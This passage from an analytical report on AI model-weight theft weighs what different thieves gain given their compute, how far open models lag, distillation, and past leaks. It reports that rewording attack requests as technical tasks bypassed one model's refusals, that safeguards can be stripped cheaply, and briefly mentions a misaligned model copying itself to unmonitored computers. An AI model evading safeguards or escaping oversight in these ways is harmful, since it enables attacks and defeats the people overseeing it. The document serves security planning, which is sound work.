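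A fivefold speed-up at OpenAI might also be smaller elsewhere, because the model may have been trained on OpenAI's code and tools, and OpenAI's researchers have far more chips to test ideas on. But that training could also help the thief. Banerjee points out that a model trained on internal documents might reveal trade secrets when asked. One reader doubted this, because current models can't explain all the methods used to make them. Such a leak seems more plausible from a research model than from a public chatbot, since a developer has good reason to train its research assistant on its own research.

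### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast, describes such a theft. Its leading American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and focuses on models that speed up AI research. China sends all the new chips it can make or smuggle to one site. In the *AI 2027* summary, that site holds millions of chips and 10% of the world's AI compute, about as much as a single top American laboratory has. China falls behind in software as OpenBrain's agents begin to speed up its research dramatically, and in February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model, Agent-2.

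This theft is so valuable because China and OpenBrain have equal compute. Suppose OpenBrain's agents multiply the results of its experiments by five, as in Banerjee's example, and China's multiply theirs by two. With equal compute, China makes 40% as much progress as OpenBrain before the theft and the same amount afterwards, until OpenBrain moves on to a better model. With a fifth of OpenBrain's compute, China would go from 8% of OpenBrain's progress to 20%. The theft makes Chinese research 2.5 times as fast in both cases, but China matches OpenBrain's pace only with the larger fleet.

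China probably has less compute than the story gives it. Nvidia's 2026 production alone should take the world's total above 40 million H100e, so the story's one-tenth share would be over 4 million, while China seems likely to have about 2.8 million at home. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, or under 1.3 million each on average. If Beijing had put half of its chips into one project at that time, the project would have had about 900,000. Matching one American developer looks difficult but possible, at least for a while, though it would be harder by the end of 2026.

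AI 2027 describes one theft by China but rates a second, of a later model, as about equally likely. It gives two main reasons for including only one. After the first theft, OpenBrain and the American government could quickly and easily make another much harder, so China would need a long time to prepare it. China also stays only two or three months behind through 2027, so it would gain too little from a second theft to make it worthwhile.

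Both reasons are sensible, but they depend on the victim noticing. Intruders who stay hidden for 14 months, as in the SolarWinds campaign, might copy several models in a row. A second theft would also be much more tempting if China's laboratories were a year behind and models kept improving as fast as TasteVal suggests.

### States with hackers but few chips

Russia, Iran and North Korea also have capable hackers, but nothing suggests that any of them has a fleet like China's. Public counts of AI chips mostly cover China and the American companies. Most of what is known about smuggling into Russia concerns components other than AI chips. Fortune (2026) cites a Ukrainian analysis that found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them originally American, and describes Chinese smuggling networks as a frequent route. Smuggling missile electronics is easier than getting, powering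 and maintaining a data centre full of AI servers, though the same middlemen could presumably supply a few hundred chips.

A modest fleet would still be useful to such a state. A thousand B300s would cost $40 million at Epoch AI's price of about $40,000 each, or up to $80 million at the premium smugglers may charge. North Korea could afford that if the allegation about its cyber budget is roughly right. A thousand chips would run between 3,500 and 7,000 agents. They could make one attempt at each of 10,000 targets in four hours to a week, depending on how much of their reading is repeated. Ten attempts at each would take between two days and ten weeks.

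The same thousand chips would be of little use for AI research. They amount to about 2,500 H100e, and even a fivefold multiplier would bring them to only 12,500, a tenth of China's training pool. A state in this position also has few leading AI researchers to use the results. It could not make money by selling access either. Banerjee's example is Russia, which he says couldn't compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

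New rules make renting a larger fleet harder. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres must now identify end users when they serve companies in countries including Russia, Iran and Cuba. A front company elsewhere might get around this rule to rent a few servers, but it would have more trouble explaining why it needed 28,000 chips.

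A state that can steal a research model but can't make much use of it might sell it to a state that can. Banerjee guesses that another country might pay over $100 million, but then doubts it because open-weight models are often only a few months behind and the buyer couldn't make money by serving the model to the public. Both reasons are weak if the model is unreleased, well ahead of anything available and able to speed up research. If Iran stole such a model and sold it to China, Iran's shortage of chips would reduce the value of the theft only by weakening its bargaining position.

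## How much does theft add to what each thief can get without it?

The price a buyer would pay for stolen weights and the benefit a thief would get from using them both depend on which models they could download for free. In the formula for the value of a theft, *b* is the thief's counterfactual gain, meaning the benefit of each task beyond what the best alternative would give. If a stolen model breaks into a certain kind of network six times in ten and a free one does so five times in ten, the theft adds one success in every ten attempts.

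Anyone can download an open-weight model or try to use a commercial one through an account. A country with its own AI laboratories can also train models, partly on the outputs of the models it would otherwise have to steal.

### The gap to open-weight models

The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open-weight model's score, find the closed model that first reached it, and count the months between the two releases. AISI did this with 70 of its narrow hacking tasks and with The Last Ones, its simulated company network. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, combines results from many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, and Raschka's *How Far Behind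 Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives an official American estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
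| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Leading open models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025. So the gap has probably narrowed, although the two estimates for GLM-5.3 show how much the measured gap depends on which tests are used.

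The gap also depends on the kind of work. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and Claude Mythos Preview at 93%. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a whole program in another language, the scores were 42% and 80%. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train on it. A thief who wants answers to hard questions would gain little from stealing the better model, but one who wants long jobs done would gain much more than the average lag suggests.

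Mozilla finds that the task length at which closed models succeed half the time doubles about every 5.5 months, so by a rough estimate, a 4.4-month lead lets them do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If an open model can handle seven hours of skilled work, the best closed model can handle about 12. Stealing the closed model adds little for tasks that both can do. Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up within a year, but that seems unlikely if they improve partly by learning from closed ones.

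### When trying again is cheaper than stealing

Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading models. In the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The best closed models finished the whole attack six or seven times in ten, compared with one time in ten for Kimi K3.

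On an undefended network, a criminal group can make up for much of that difference by trying again. To succeed 20 times, it would need about 200 attempts with Kimi K3, or about 33 with a stolen model that succeeds six times in ten. If both models cost as much to run as V4-Pro, the theft would save about $23,000 and 15 days on one server, which is too little to justify spending $1 million on a break-in.

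Retrying doesn't help if the first failure alerts the victim, or if the free model can't do the job at all. ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack models can build from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most capable models ran code of their choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. A larger inference budget might have produced an occasional success, but a criminal group couldn't plan on it. Most of the value of a theft therefore comes from tasks on which the best free model almost always fails.

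### How long a stolen lead lasts

A stolen model stays the same while open models improve, so its lead over them is temporary. The measured lags are only a guide to how long the lead will last, because they show how long ago a closed model reached the level of today's open models, not how long open models will take to reach the level of today's closed ones.

The gap also widens in the time between open releases. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. These figures compare open models with closed ones that the public could use, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

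Claude Mythos Preview's lead, for example, has already run out, at least for one kind of work. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 as the first that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. According to AsiaOne, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests and Mythos in 14%. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, so the lead lasted four or five months.

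Closed models are still well ahead in longer operations. AsiaOne reports that of 13 multi-stage attacks designed by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that open models have enough hacking knowledge but are less reliable in long operations, especially after setbacks.

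The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in fields such as hacking. Its main example is GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview, which was already five months old. A lead of less than six months for this one ability is worrying for defenders, but it still gives a thief a few months of advantage.

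How much use a thief gets from those months depends on how many chips it has. The next table assumes the speed measured for V4-Pro and tasks of 100 million tokens each. The small thief has one server with eight B200s, and the large one has 28,000 B200s, enough to run 100,000 agents.

| Lead left when work starts | Tasks on one server | Tasks on 28,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2,350 | 8.2 million |
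| 4 months | 1,340 | 4.7 million |
| 2 months | 670 | 2.4 million |

Seven months is a generous estimate, because the thief may not get the weights until the model has been out for some time, and then has to get the model running properly without the developer's help. A three-month delay reduces the work each thief could do by about 40%, or 3.5 million tasks for the state. A group that needs only 20 tasks loses nothing, because its server can finish them in two days.

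The fleet also lets a state profit from a much smaller advantage. If the stolen model's results are worth $10 more per task than a free model's, and both cost the same to run, the state gains $82 million over seven months and the group gains $23,500. A theft that costs $10 million would pay off for the state, but the group would need a far larger advantage per task, which it is likely to find only in work that free models can't do.

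### Using the model through an account

Someone who wants a released model's abilities can try to use it as a customer. Customers get the latest version and run it on the developer's chips, which matters to anyone who has few of their own. They still face safeguards, monitoring and account bans, though some will find ways around them. Fasano and colleagues tried simple techniques for getting past safeguards and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time with GLM-5.3, but never with Claude. Anthropic was testing its own product, and more determined attackers might have done better.

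Closing an account doesn't necessarily stop its user for long. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American security think tank CNAS, describes a trade in unauthorised access to American models, aimed mostly at Chinese customers who can't buy access directly. One seller of access to Claude had made more than 50,000 sales. Another business lists the cost of bans among its ordinary operating expenses. In 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models so that customers could make sexual images of people without their consent. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

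For a short job, such as writing one program, this kind of access may be nearly as good as the weights. It is worse for a hacking operation that takes days, since the developer may notice and cut it off halfway. It is worse still for a spy agency, which wouldn't want to send secret documents to an American company. An open-weight model would keep those documents private but would be weaker. Stolen weights give the thief both the strongest model and privacy, a combination that no legal alternative offers to a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group.

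### Distillation

Chinese developers can also use distillation as a substitute for stolen weights. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing so. According to a summary of the agencies' advisory in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and the Chinese government is probably aware of it. The agencies consider distillation central to the companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

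CNAS argued in June that distillation gets around the protections developers have spent heavily on for their weights, because it needs only the model's answers. The copier can have the stronger model write training examples, show its reasoning, clean up data or grade the attempts of the model in training. Grading is valuable for problems whose answers are hard to check. This work runs on American chips, so Chinese developers can keep their own scarce chips for other things.

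The direct saving in chip time looks small, at least for the campaigns that are public. Anthropic counted a combined 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and CNAS cites an estimate that these totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Even if all 400 billion were output tokens, which take longer to process than input tokens, 28,000 B200s running a model like V4-Pro could generate them in less than a day. The chip time would cost about $5 million at rental prices. The undetected total is probably larger, but the main benefit must be the quality of the answers. A weaker model might need a huge number of attempts to produce equally good answers, and on some problems it might never succeed.

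It is hard to say how much the Chinese models have gained from distillation. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same model with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closest to American ones in fields like programming, which could be a result of distillation or of their developers concentrating on the most profitable skills. CNAS argues that capable companies in a very competitive market wouldn't keep using distillation if it weren't worthwhile. This is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but not that it provides most of what a thief would gain by stealing the weights.

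Distillation has several limits that theft doesn't. The copier needs access to the model, so it can't distill a developer's unreleased models. American developers usually hide the model's full reasoning, although CNAS says people can sometimes trick the model into revealing it. The copier also needs a good model of its own to train, and the chips and engineers to train it. By the time training ends, the original developer may have a better model.

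Some abilities may also be harder to copy than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. This would make sense if safeguards block most hacking requests, leaving few good answers to learn from. However, Z.ai is also among the accused companies, and its GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks even though Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview. Z.ai either learned enough from other models or developed much of the ability itself.

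Stolen weights would also make distillation easier for a country that already distils American models. The thief could read all of the model's reasoning, remove its safeguards and ask it anything, and record the probability it gives to every possible next token instead of only the token it chose. The thief also wouldn't need accounts that the developer could ban. It would have to supply the chips, but the token counts above suggest that a few thousand would be enough.

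### What is left for small groups to steal

Small groups can't distil a frontier model, but they benefit when Chinese companies do it and publish the resulting weights. The House committee reports that anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Removing safeguards is often unnecessary. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused to build an attack when the request was worded as an ordinary technical task. It was also much more likely than American models to answer sensitive questions about biology.

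Terrorist groups have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and reliable. Open-weight models with their safeguards removed suit them well, because they are available on the same public websites as the originals and nobody can withdraw them or see how people use them. Removing the safeguards sometimes makes a model less capable, and the largest models are too big for a home computer. But somebody with enough chips could run such a model as a service and sell accounts, so a cell wouldn't need its own server.

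A stolen frontier model would probably add little to the advice on weapons that a free model can give. The best free models score nearly as well as the best models overall on science questions, which suggests that they have most of the same scientific knowledge, although exam questions are an imperfect guide to solving problems in a laboratory.

Criminals are already using free models. The House committee cites public reports that someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days in late September and early October 2026. The attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker evidently didn't need stolen weights, though better weights might have made the attacks quicker or harder to detect.

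### Where theft still adds a great deal

The alternatives to theft are much worse when a developer has made a sudden advance and doesn't sell the result, as was the case with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) describes the model's ability to build attacks as a step change from earlier models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, who wrote the paper, were most concerned that it could turn individual flaws into working tools and combine those tools into a complete attack. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its model as a breakthrough, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also concluded that it was a major advance.

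A lag measured in months can hide a jump like this. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, CAISI put it four months behind the frontier in hacking because it matched Opus 4.6, from February. But GLM-5.2 scored 21% of the possible points on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview, which had been out for two months. AISI warned at the time that its estimates didn't predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

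Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A criminal group with the weights could have looked for the same flaws before the software's owners fixed them. The group couldn't have bought ordinary access, and there was no open model of similar ability until August. Even a thief with one server would have gained a lot in that period, since a few unknown flaws in widely used software can give access to thousands of networks. The weights' value would have fallen quickly as the defenders published their fixes.

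Stealing an unreleased model also gives the thief the months before release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months and open models catch up four to seven months after its release, someone who steals it at the start has a lead of seven to ten months over open models. In ten months, a state with a large fleet could do roughly one and a half times as much work as in seven, or more if the model speeds up AI research.

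China would gain less than this suggests from many thefts, because its companies make the leading open-weight models and may have better ones that they haven't published. Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminals depend more on what others release. That supply could shrink, since the House committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, about twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, a stolen model's lead in general ability would last about six months instead of three for everyone outside China.

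## How should a threat model of weight theft be written?

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do, what they want and what harm would follow. Security teams use it to decide which attacks to prepare for and how much to spend. For model weights, many analysts simplify by assuming that whoever has the file can make full use of the model.

RAND came close to taking this shortcut in 2024, when it called unrestricted abuse of a stolen model "eminently feasible". Two well-known descriptions of weight theft show what it leaves out.

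### A foreign power with an unknown number of chips

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three hypothetical emergencies, including the theft of a model's weights. In that scenario, an American company has a model that speeds up its AI research about tenfold, and plans to pause further development until it has better safeguards. A foreign power then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. The foreign power either loses control of them, or keeps control and attacks other countries.

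The scenario covers the model's abilities, the company's culture and security, public opinion and the government's awareness of the danger, but not how many chips the foreign power has. In a footnote, Wasil and colleagues quote an earlier RAND report's claim that a thief could sometimes use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it".

The number of chips matters a lot here because the foreign power needs them for experiments as well as for running the model. With 1,000 B300s, even a tenfold speed-up would give it only about a fifth as much effective compute as ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino assigns to training in China. Runaway AI progress seems unlikely in a country with so few chips. The cyberattacks are still plausible because they take far fewer.

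Including compute in the threat model would also give the government more options after a theft. Wasil and colleagues think it would have few, because nobody can "unrelease" the weights, so they concentrate on prevention. But in their scenario about losing control of AI, they suggest that the United States might limit China's access to compute, and that analysts could watch for sudden large purchases of AI hardware. Both measures would be just as useful against a thief who needs tens of thousands of chips.

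### Is a stolen model like an open-weight model?

In a short box on weight security in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, but potentially without any of the mitigations. They don't mention the thief's compute.

The comparison with an open-weight model fits a leak, after which anyone can download the file, better than a theft in which the thief keeps the file private. Many people with chips or cloud accounts can run an open-weight model, but only the thief can run a private copy, using whatever chips he or she can get. Bengio and colleagues also include amateur hackers among the people who might want a frontier model. RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur would rent a B200 server for under 16 hours, enough for about seven tasks of 100 million tokens each on a model like V4-Pro.

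The same chapter describes a better way to assess open-weight models, which is to estimate how much risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. For a theft, the equivalent measure would be the thief's counterfactual gain, or what the thief could do with the stolen weights that they couldn't do otherwise. The chapter warns that such estimates are difficult and that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

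A stolen model could be more dangerous than an open-weight model with the same test scores, because its developer may have expected to keep the weights private and relied on monitoring, which a thief escapes. A developer who plans to publish a model can instead remove dangerous material from its training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training.

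### Eight entries

A more useful threat model would have an entry for each of these:

- Who steals the weights. RAND's attacker classes belong here.
- Who runs the model, which may be somebody else.
- What they want it for.
- How many tasks that takes, including failed attempts.
- How many tokens each task takes.
- How many chips the user can get, and for how long.
- The best model the user could get without the theft.
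- How many months that alternative needs to catch up.

The tasks, the tokens and the speed of the chips determine how long the work takes. If the work takes longer than the alternative needs to catch up, the user can finish only part of it before then. The next step is to estimate how much of the same work the alternative could have done. This method uses the same quantities as the formula for the value of a theft, but treats the thief and the user separately.

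The entries affect one another. For example, AISI measured a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 using five attempts of at most 2.5 million tokens each, and a seven-month lag using attempts of up to 100 million. The tests differ in other ways too, but a lag measured on short tasks may be too low for a thief who wants to use the model for long ones.

The table gives the entries for four cases. The amounts of work are invented, and the times assume V4-Pro's size and measured speed on B200s. A larger stolen model could take ten times as long.

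| Entry | Ransomware group | Terrorist cell | State with strong hackers and few chips | State with a large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who steals | The group, through a bribed employee | Somebody else | Its intelligence service | Its intelligence service |
| Who runs the model | The group | The cell | The intelligence service | A national AI laboratory |
| Purpose | Breaking into 50 companies | Advice on one weapon | Breaking into 10,000 networks | AI research |
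| Tasks | 500 (10 attempts per company) | 20 hard questions | 100,000 (10 attempts per network) | 10,000 agents working full time |
| Tokens per task | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million | 39 million a day per agent |
| Chips available | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | About 51,000 |
| Best alternative | Open-weight models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models | Its own models |
| Months until it catches up | 4 to 7 | A few | 4 to 7 | 5 to 6 |
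| Time the work takes | 45 days | 2 to 3 days | 10 weeks | As long as the lead lasts |
| Entry that decides the case | Best alternative | Best alternative | Chips available | Months until it catches up |

### The ransomware group

The group's 500 attempts would cost about $70,000 on one rented server, and the group would finish them well before free models caught up. More chips would speed this up but wouldn't change the result much. The result depends mainly on how many of the same companies the group could break into with a free model.

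On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten and the best closed models in at least six, which allows a rough estimate of how much a stolen model would help the group. If the group can make ten attempts at each company, Kimi K3 has a 65% chance of getting into each one, so it would get into about 33 of the 50. A stolen closed model would get into practically all of them. But the group could get into about as many with Kimi K3 by attacking another 27 companies, which would add about $37,500 in running costs if Kimi K3 costs as much to run as V4-Pro.

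If every company notices the first attempt and shuts the attacker out, the group gets into five companies with Kimi K3, which is free, and 30 with the stolen model. To reach 30 with Kimi K3, it would have to attack 250 more companies. A theft is therefore worth much more to a gang that attacks alert companies, or wants a particular victim, than to one that can choose from thousands of careless companies. These estimates assume that the attempts are independent and that the attacker is already inside the network, so the real figures would probably be lower for both models.

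GLM-5.2 has the same weakness in long operations as Kimi K3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model showed comparable technical depth on bounded tasks but completed none of the longer attack scenarios, where three older closed models did better.

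Even a gang with stolen weights might use a free model for the easy steps. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's costs as about $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for V4-Pro, on individual tasks that both models could solve reliably.

### The terrorist cell

A single server could answer 20 questions that take 100 million tokens each in two or three days, even if each needs one long chain of reasoning, because it can work on all 20 at once. A terrorist cell could afford the rent of about $4,000, so it would gain little from stolen weights only if the free alternative is almost as good.

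The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* covers a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

A small group with a long-term plan could also wait for a free model that answers its questions, whereas a ransomware gang loses business every month it works with a worse model. If the group can wait, a theft mainly brings the danger forward by a few months. Those months could still be valuable to the people preparing defences against biological attacks.

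The answer would change if a new closed model improved as sharply in biology as Mythos Preview did in hacking. For a while, no free model could adequately replace it, and the cell could get everything it needed from one server.

### The state with strong hackers and few chips

A state with 1,000 chips could complete between 170,000 and 290,000 tasks of this size in the four to seven months before free models catch up. That is more than enough for ten attempts at each of 10,000 networks. If the stolen model needs ten times as much chip time, the state could complete only 17,000 to 29,000 tasks, or two to three attempts per network.

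The state's options also depend on how many chips it has. With 1,000, it can run a large hacking campaign, but it can't give an agent to every official or keep up with a leading country in AI research. A threat model that names the user only as a "hostile state" would include all three projects. The quality of free models also matters to this state, particularly for attacks on alert targets, but it doesn't determine which of these projects are possible.

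### The state with a large fleet

For AI research, the state in the last column could use all the compute that Corvino assigns to training in China, equivalent to about 51,000 B200s. The 10,000 agents would need only 2,800 of them, leaving the rest for experiments. The earlier example with 100,000 agents showed that adding more would help little, so the main question is how far the stolen model is ahead of the state's own.

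The leading Chinese open-weight model is two to three months behind released American models in general ability. Stealing an American model three months before its release would therefore put China five or six months ahead of where its own models are, or less if its laboratories have better models that they haven't published.

A stolen model with a six-month lead gives a state more than three times as much extra research as one with a three-month lead, if efficiency at choosing experiments keeps doubling every three months, as in TasteVal, and the state's own models improve at the same rate. Under those assumptions, the model with the six-month lead starts out four times as efficient as the state's own, is twice as efficient after three months, and has no advantage after six. Over those six months, the state gets about 1.8 times as much from its experiments as it would with its own models.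 A three-month lead gives it 1.4 times as much, and only for three months.

This counts only the choice of experiments, but a few months probably matter more than a few thousand extra agents for any ability that improves this fast.

### When the thief and the user are different

The main objection to classifying thieves by how much compute they have is that a thief can pass the weights to someone else. A hacker with a laptop might sell them to a government, or an employee might post them online. The harm then doesn't depend on the thief's own compute, so the threat model needs separate entries for who steals the weights and who runs the model.

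The objection is particularly strong for sales, because a difference in compute gives two parties a reason to trade. In the earlier example, where a stolen model is worth $10 more per task than a free one, a group with one server gains $23,500 before free models catch up, and a state with 28,000 chips gains $82 million. A sale at any price between those two amounts would leave both better off.

The price may still be low. Open-weight models compete with the stolen one, and a buyer would have difficulty selling access at a profit. Banerjee points out that the weights also reveal little about how to build the next model, and he expects a developer to respond to the theft of an unreleased model by releasing its best one. He assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would want to buy the weights. But he adds that a thief who can get the weights has probably taken many of the developer's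 research secrets too, and presumably those would also be for sale.

The practical problems of a sale may be more of an obstacle for an intelligence service or a research laboratory. The buyer would want to test the model before paying, the seller could sell the same file to a rival, and the lead would shrink with every week of negotiation. A state with good hackers might also prefer to steal the weights itself.

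### Publication

A state has good reasons not to publish a model it has stolen. Banerjee points out that the state would suffer diplomatically if the world learned of the theft, and that the developer could easily confirm the model was its own. He also thinks a thief may get only one chance, because developers would tighten their security in response. Publishing the model would alert them to the theft and also give the model to the state's rivals.

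Activists who believe that AI should be open to everyone might publish stolen weights. Banerjee considers this very unlikely unless AI makes hacking so much easier that low-skilled groups can break into the leading laboratories. In that case, he argues, states would be a greater worry. But the people responsible for the best-known leaks probably already had legitimate access, so they didn't need to hack anything.

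Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. A researcher who posts as shawwn (2023) thought the source was an approved recipient who had accidentally included a personal download link with the files. For a while, people could use that link to download LLaMA from Meta's servers.

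Meta disabled the link within two hours of shawwn publicising it. It took shawwn another 90 minutes, during a party, to upload a complete copy to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy disappeared from GitHub, but thousands of people had probably downloaded the model by then. Meta said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023).

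Strangers then did the work that a private thief would have had to do alone. The first users got poor results and concluded that LLaMA was bad, but Shawwn traced the problem to the default settings in Meta's code and published a fix. Georgi Gerganov wrote software that ran a compressed version on a laptop. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, describes using it on 11 March. Two days later somebody had a small LLaMA model running on a phone, at 26 seconds per token.

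The Mistral leak of January 2024 was similar. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* traces it to an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a company with early access to Mistral's models. The file was a compressed version of an old model, with a watermark that could help identify it. Mistral's chief executive didn't demand its removal and only suggested in a comment on the page that the poster might credit the company. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that users soon found the model matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most tests.

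Neither leak seems to have led to a disaster. In a letter from the U.S. Senate (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that anyone could use LLaMA without monitoring or oversight. But three months after the leak, their main example of its use was a program that created profiles and held conversations on the dating app Tinder. This is weak evidence about what a leak would do today, because LLaMA was much less capable than current models.

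### Why publication removes the compute limit

The people who leaked LLaMA and Mistral's model didn't need any chips, because everyone who downloaded the files used their own. Frontier models are now much harder to run at home. V4-Pro has about 25 times as many weights as the largest LLaMA model. While shawwn could run that LLaMA model on a single chip rented for about $2 an hour, the server for V4-Pro costs $64 an hour. Few hobbyists would run a stolen model of that size, but companies with data centres could run it and sell access.

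That would also make small jobs cheaper. One long chain of reasoning that costs a private thief almost $4,000 would cost $144 at DeepInfra's prices for V4-Pro, because a host can share each server among many customers.

Reputable hosts would probably refuse to serve a model they knew was stolen. Bengio and colleagues think that removing copies from the main websites significantly hinders casual users, but determined people can still find the files elsewhere. People already sell unauthorised access to American models, which suggests that somebody would offer a stolen one too.

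As Ord's argument implies, each person who downloads a leaked model is limited by the chips they have. But 10,000 groups with one eight-chip server each would have 80,000 chips, almost three times as many as the state that runs 100,000 agents. For a published model, the threat model should therefore list "anyone" as the user and count all the chips that hosts and individuals might be willing to use. Defenders could download the model too, so publication is less one-sided than a secret theft.

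### Proxies

A state can also let an allied militia or criminal group use a stolen model. If it hands over the weights, it can't take them back, and the group might sell or publish them. Giving the group an account on the state's servers seems safer for the state, which can then watch how the group uses the model and cut off access.

Even a state with only 1,000 chips could do this with one eight-chip server, less than 1% of its total. The group would have as many chips as the ransomware gang in the table, but it wouldn't have to pay for the theft, rent a server or get the model working.

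Sharing a stolen model would be risky for the state, though. If a group suddenly carries out much better attacks, investigators may suspect that it has a stolen model, and the state could lose an advantage that its own spies were using quietly. For ordinary crime or sabotage, the state could give the group a free model without that risk. It has a reason to share the stolen one only when the group needs something that free models can't do, so the best alternative matters as much here as it does for a gang that steals the weights itself.

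Banerjee also mentions that a misaligned model might copy itself to computers nobody monitors, where it too would need enough chips to run.

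## What should be secured first, and against whom?

A developer can't protect every model against every thief, so it has to choose which thefts to prevent. That choice is usually described using RAND's five security levels, each of which corresponds to one of RAND's attacker classes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) summarises the levels roughly as follows.

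| Level | Attackers that the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, mainly states |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND is more cautious about SL5 than about the other levels. It says a system at those levels can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop, but that an SL5 system could only plausibly be claimed to do so.

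### What the higher levels require

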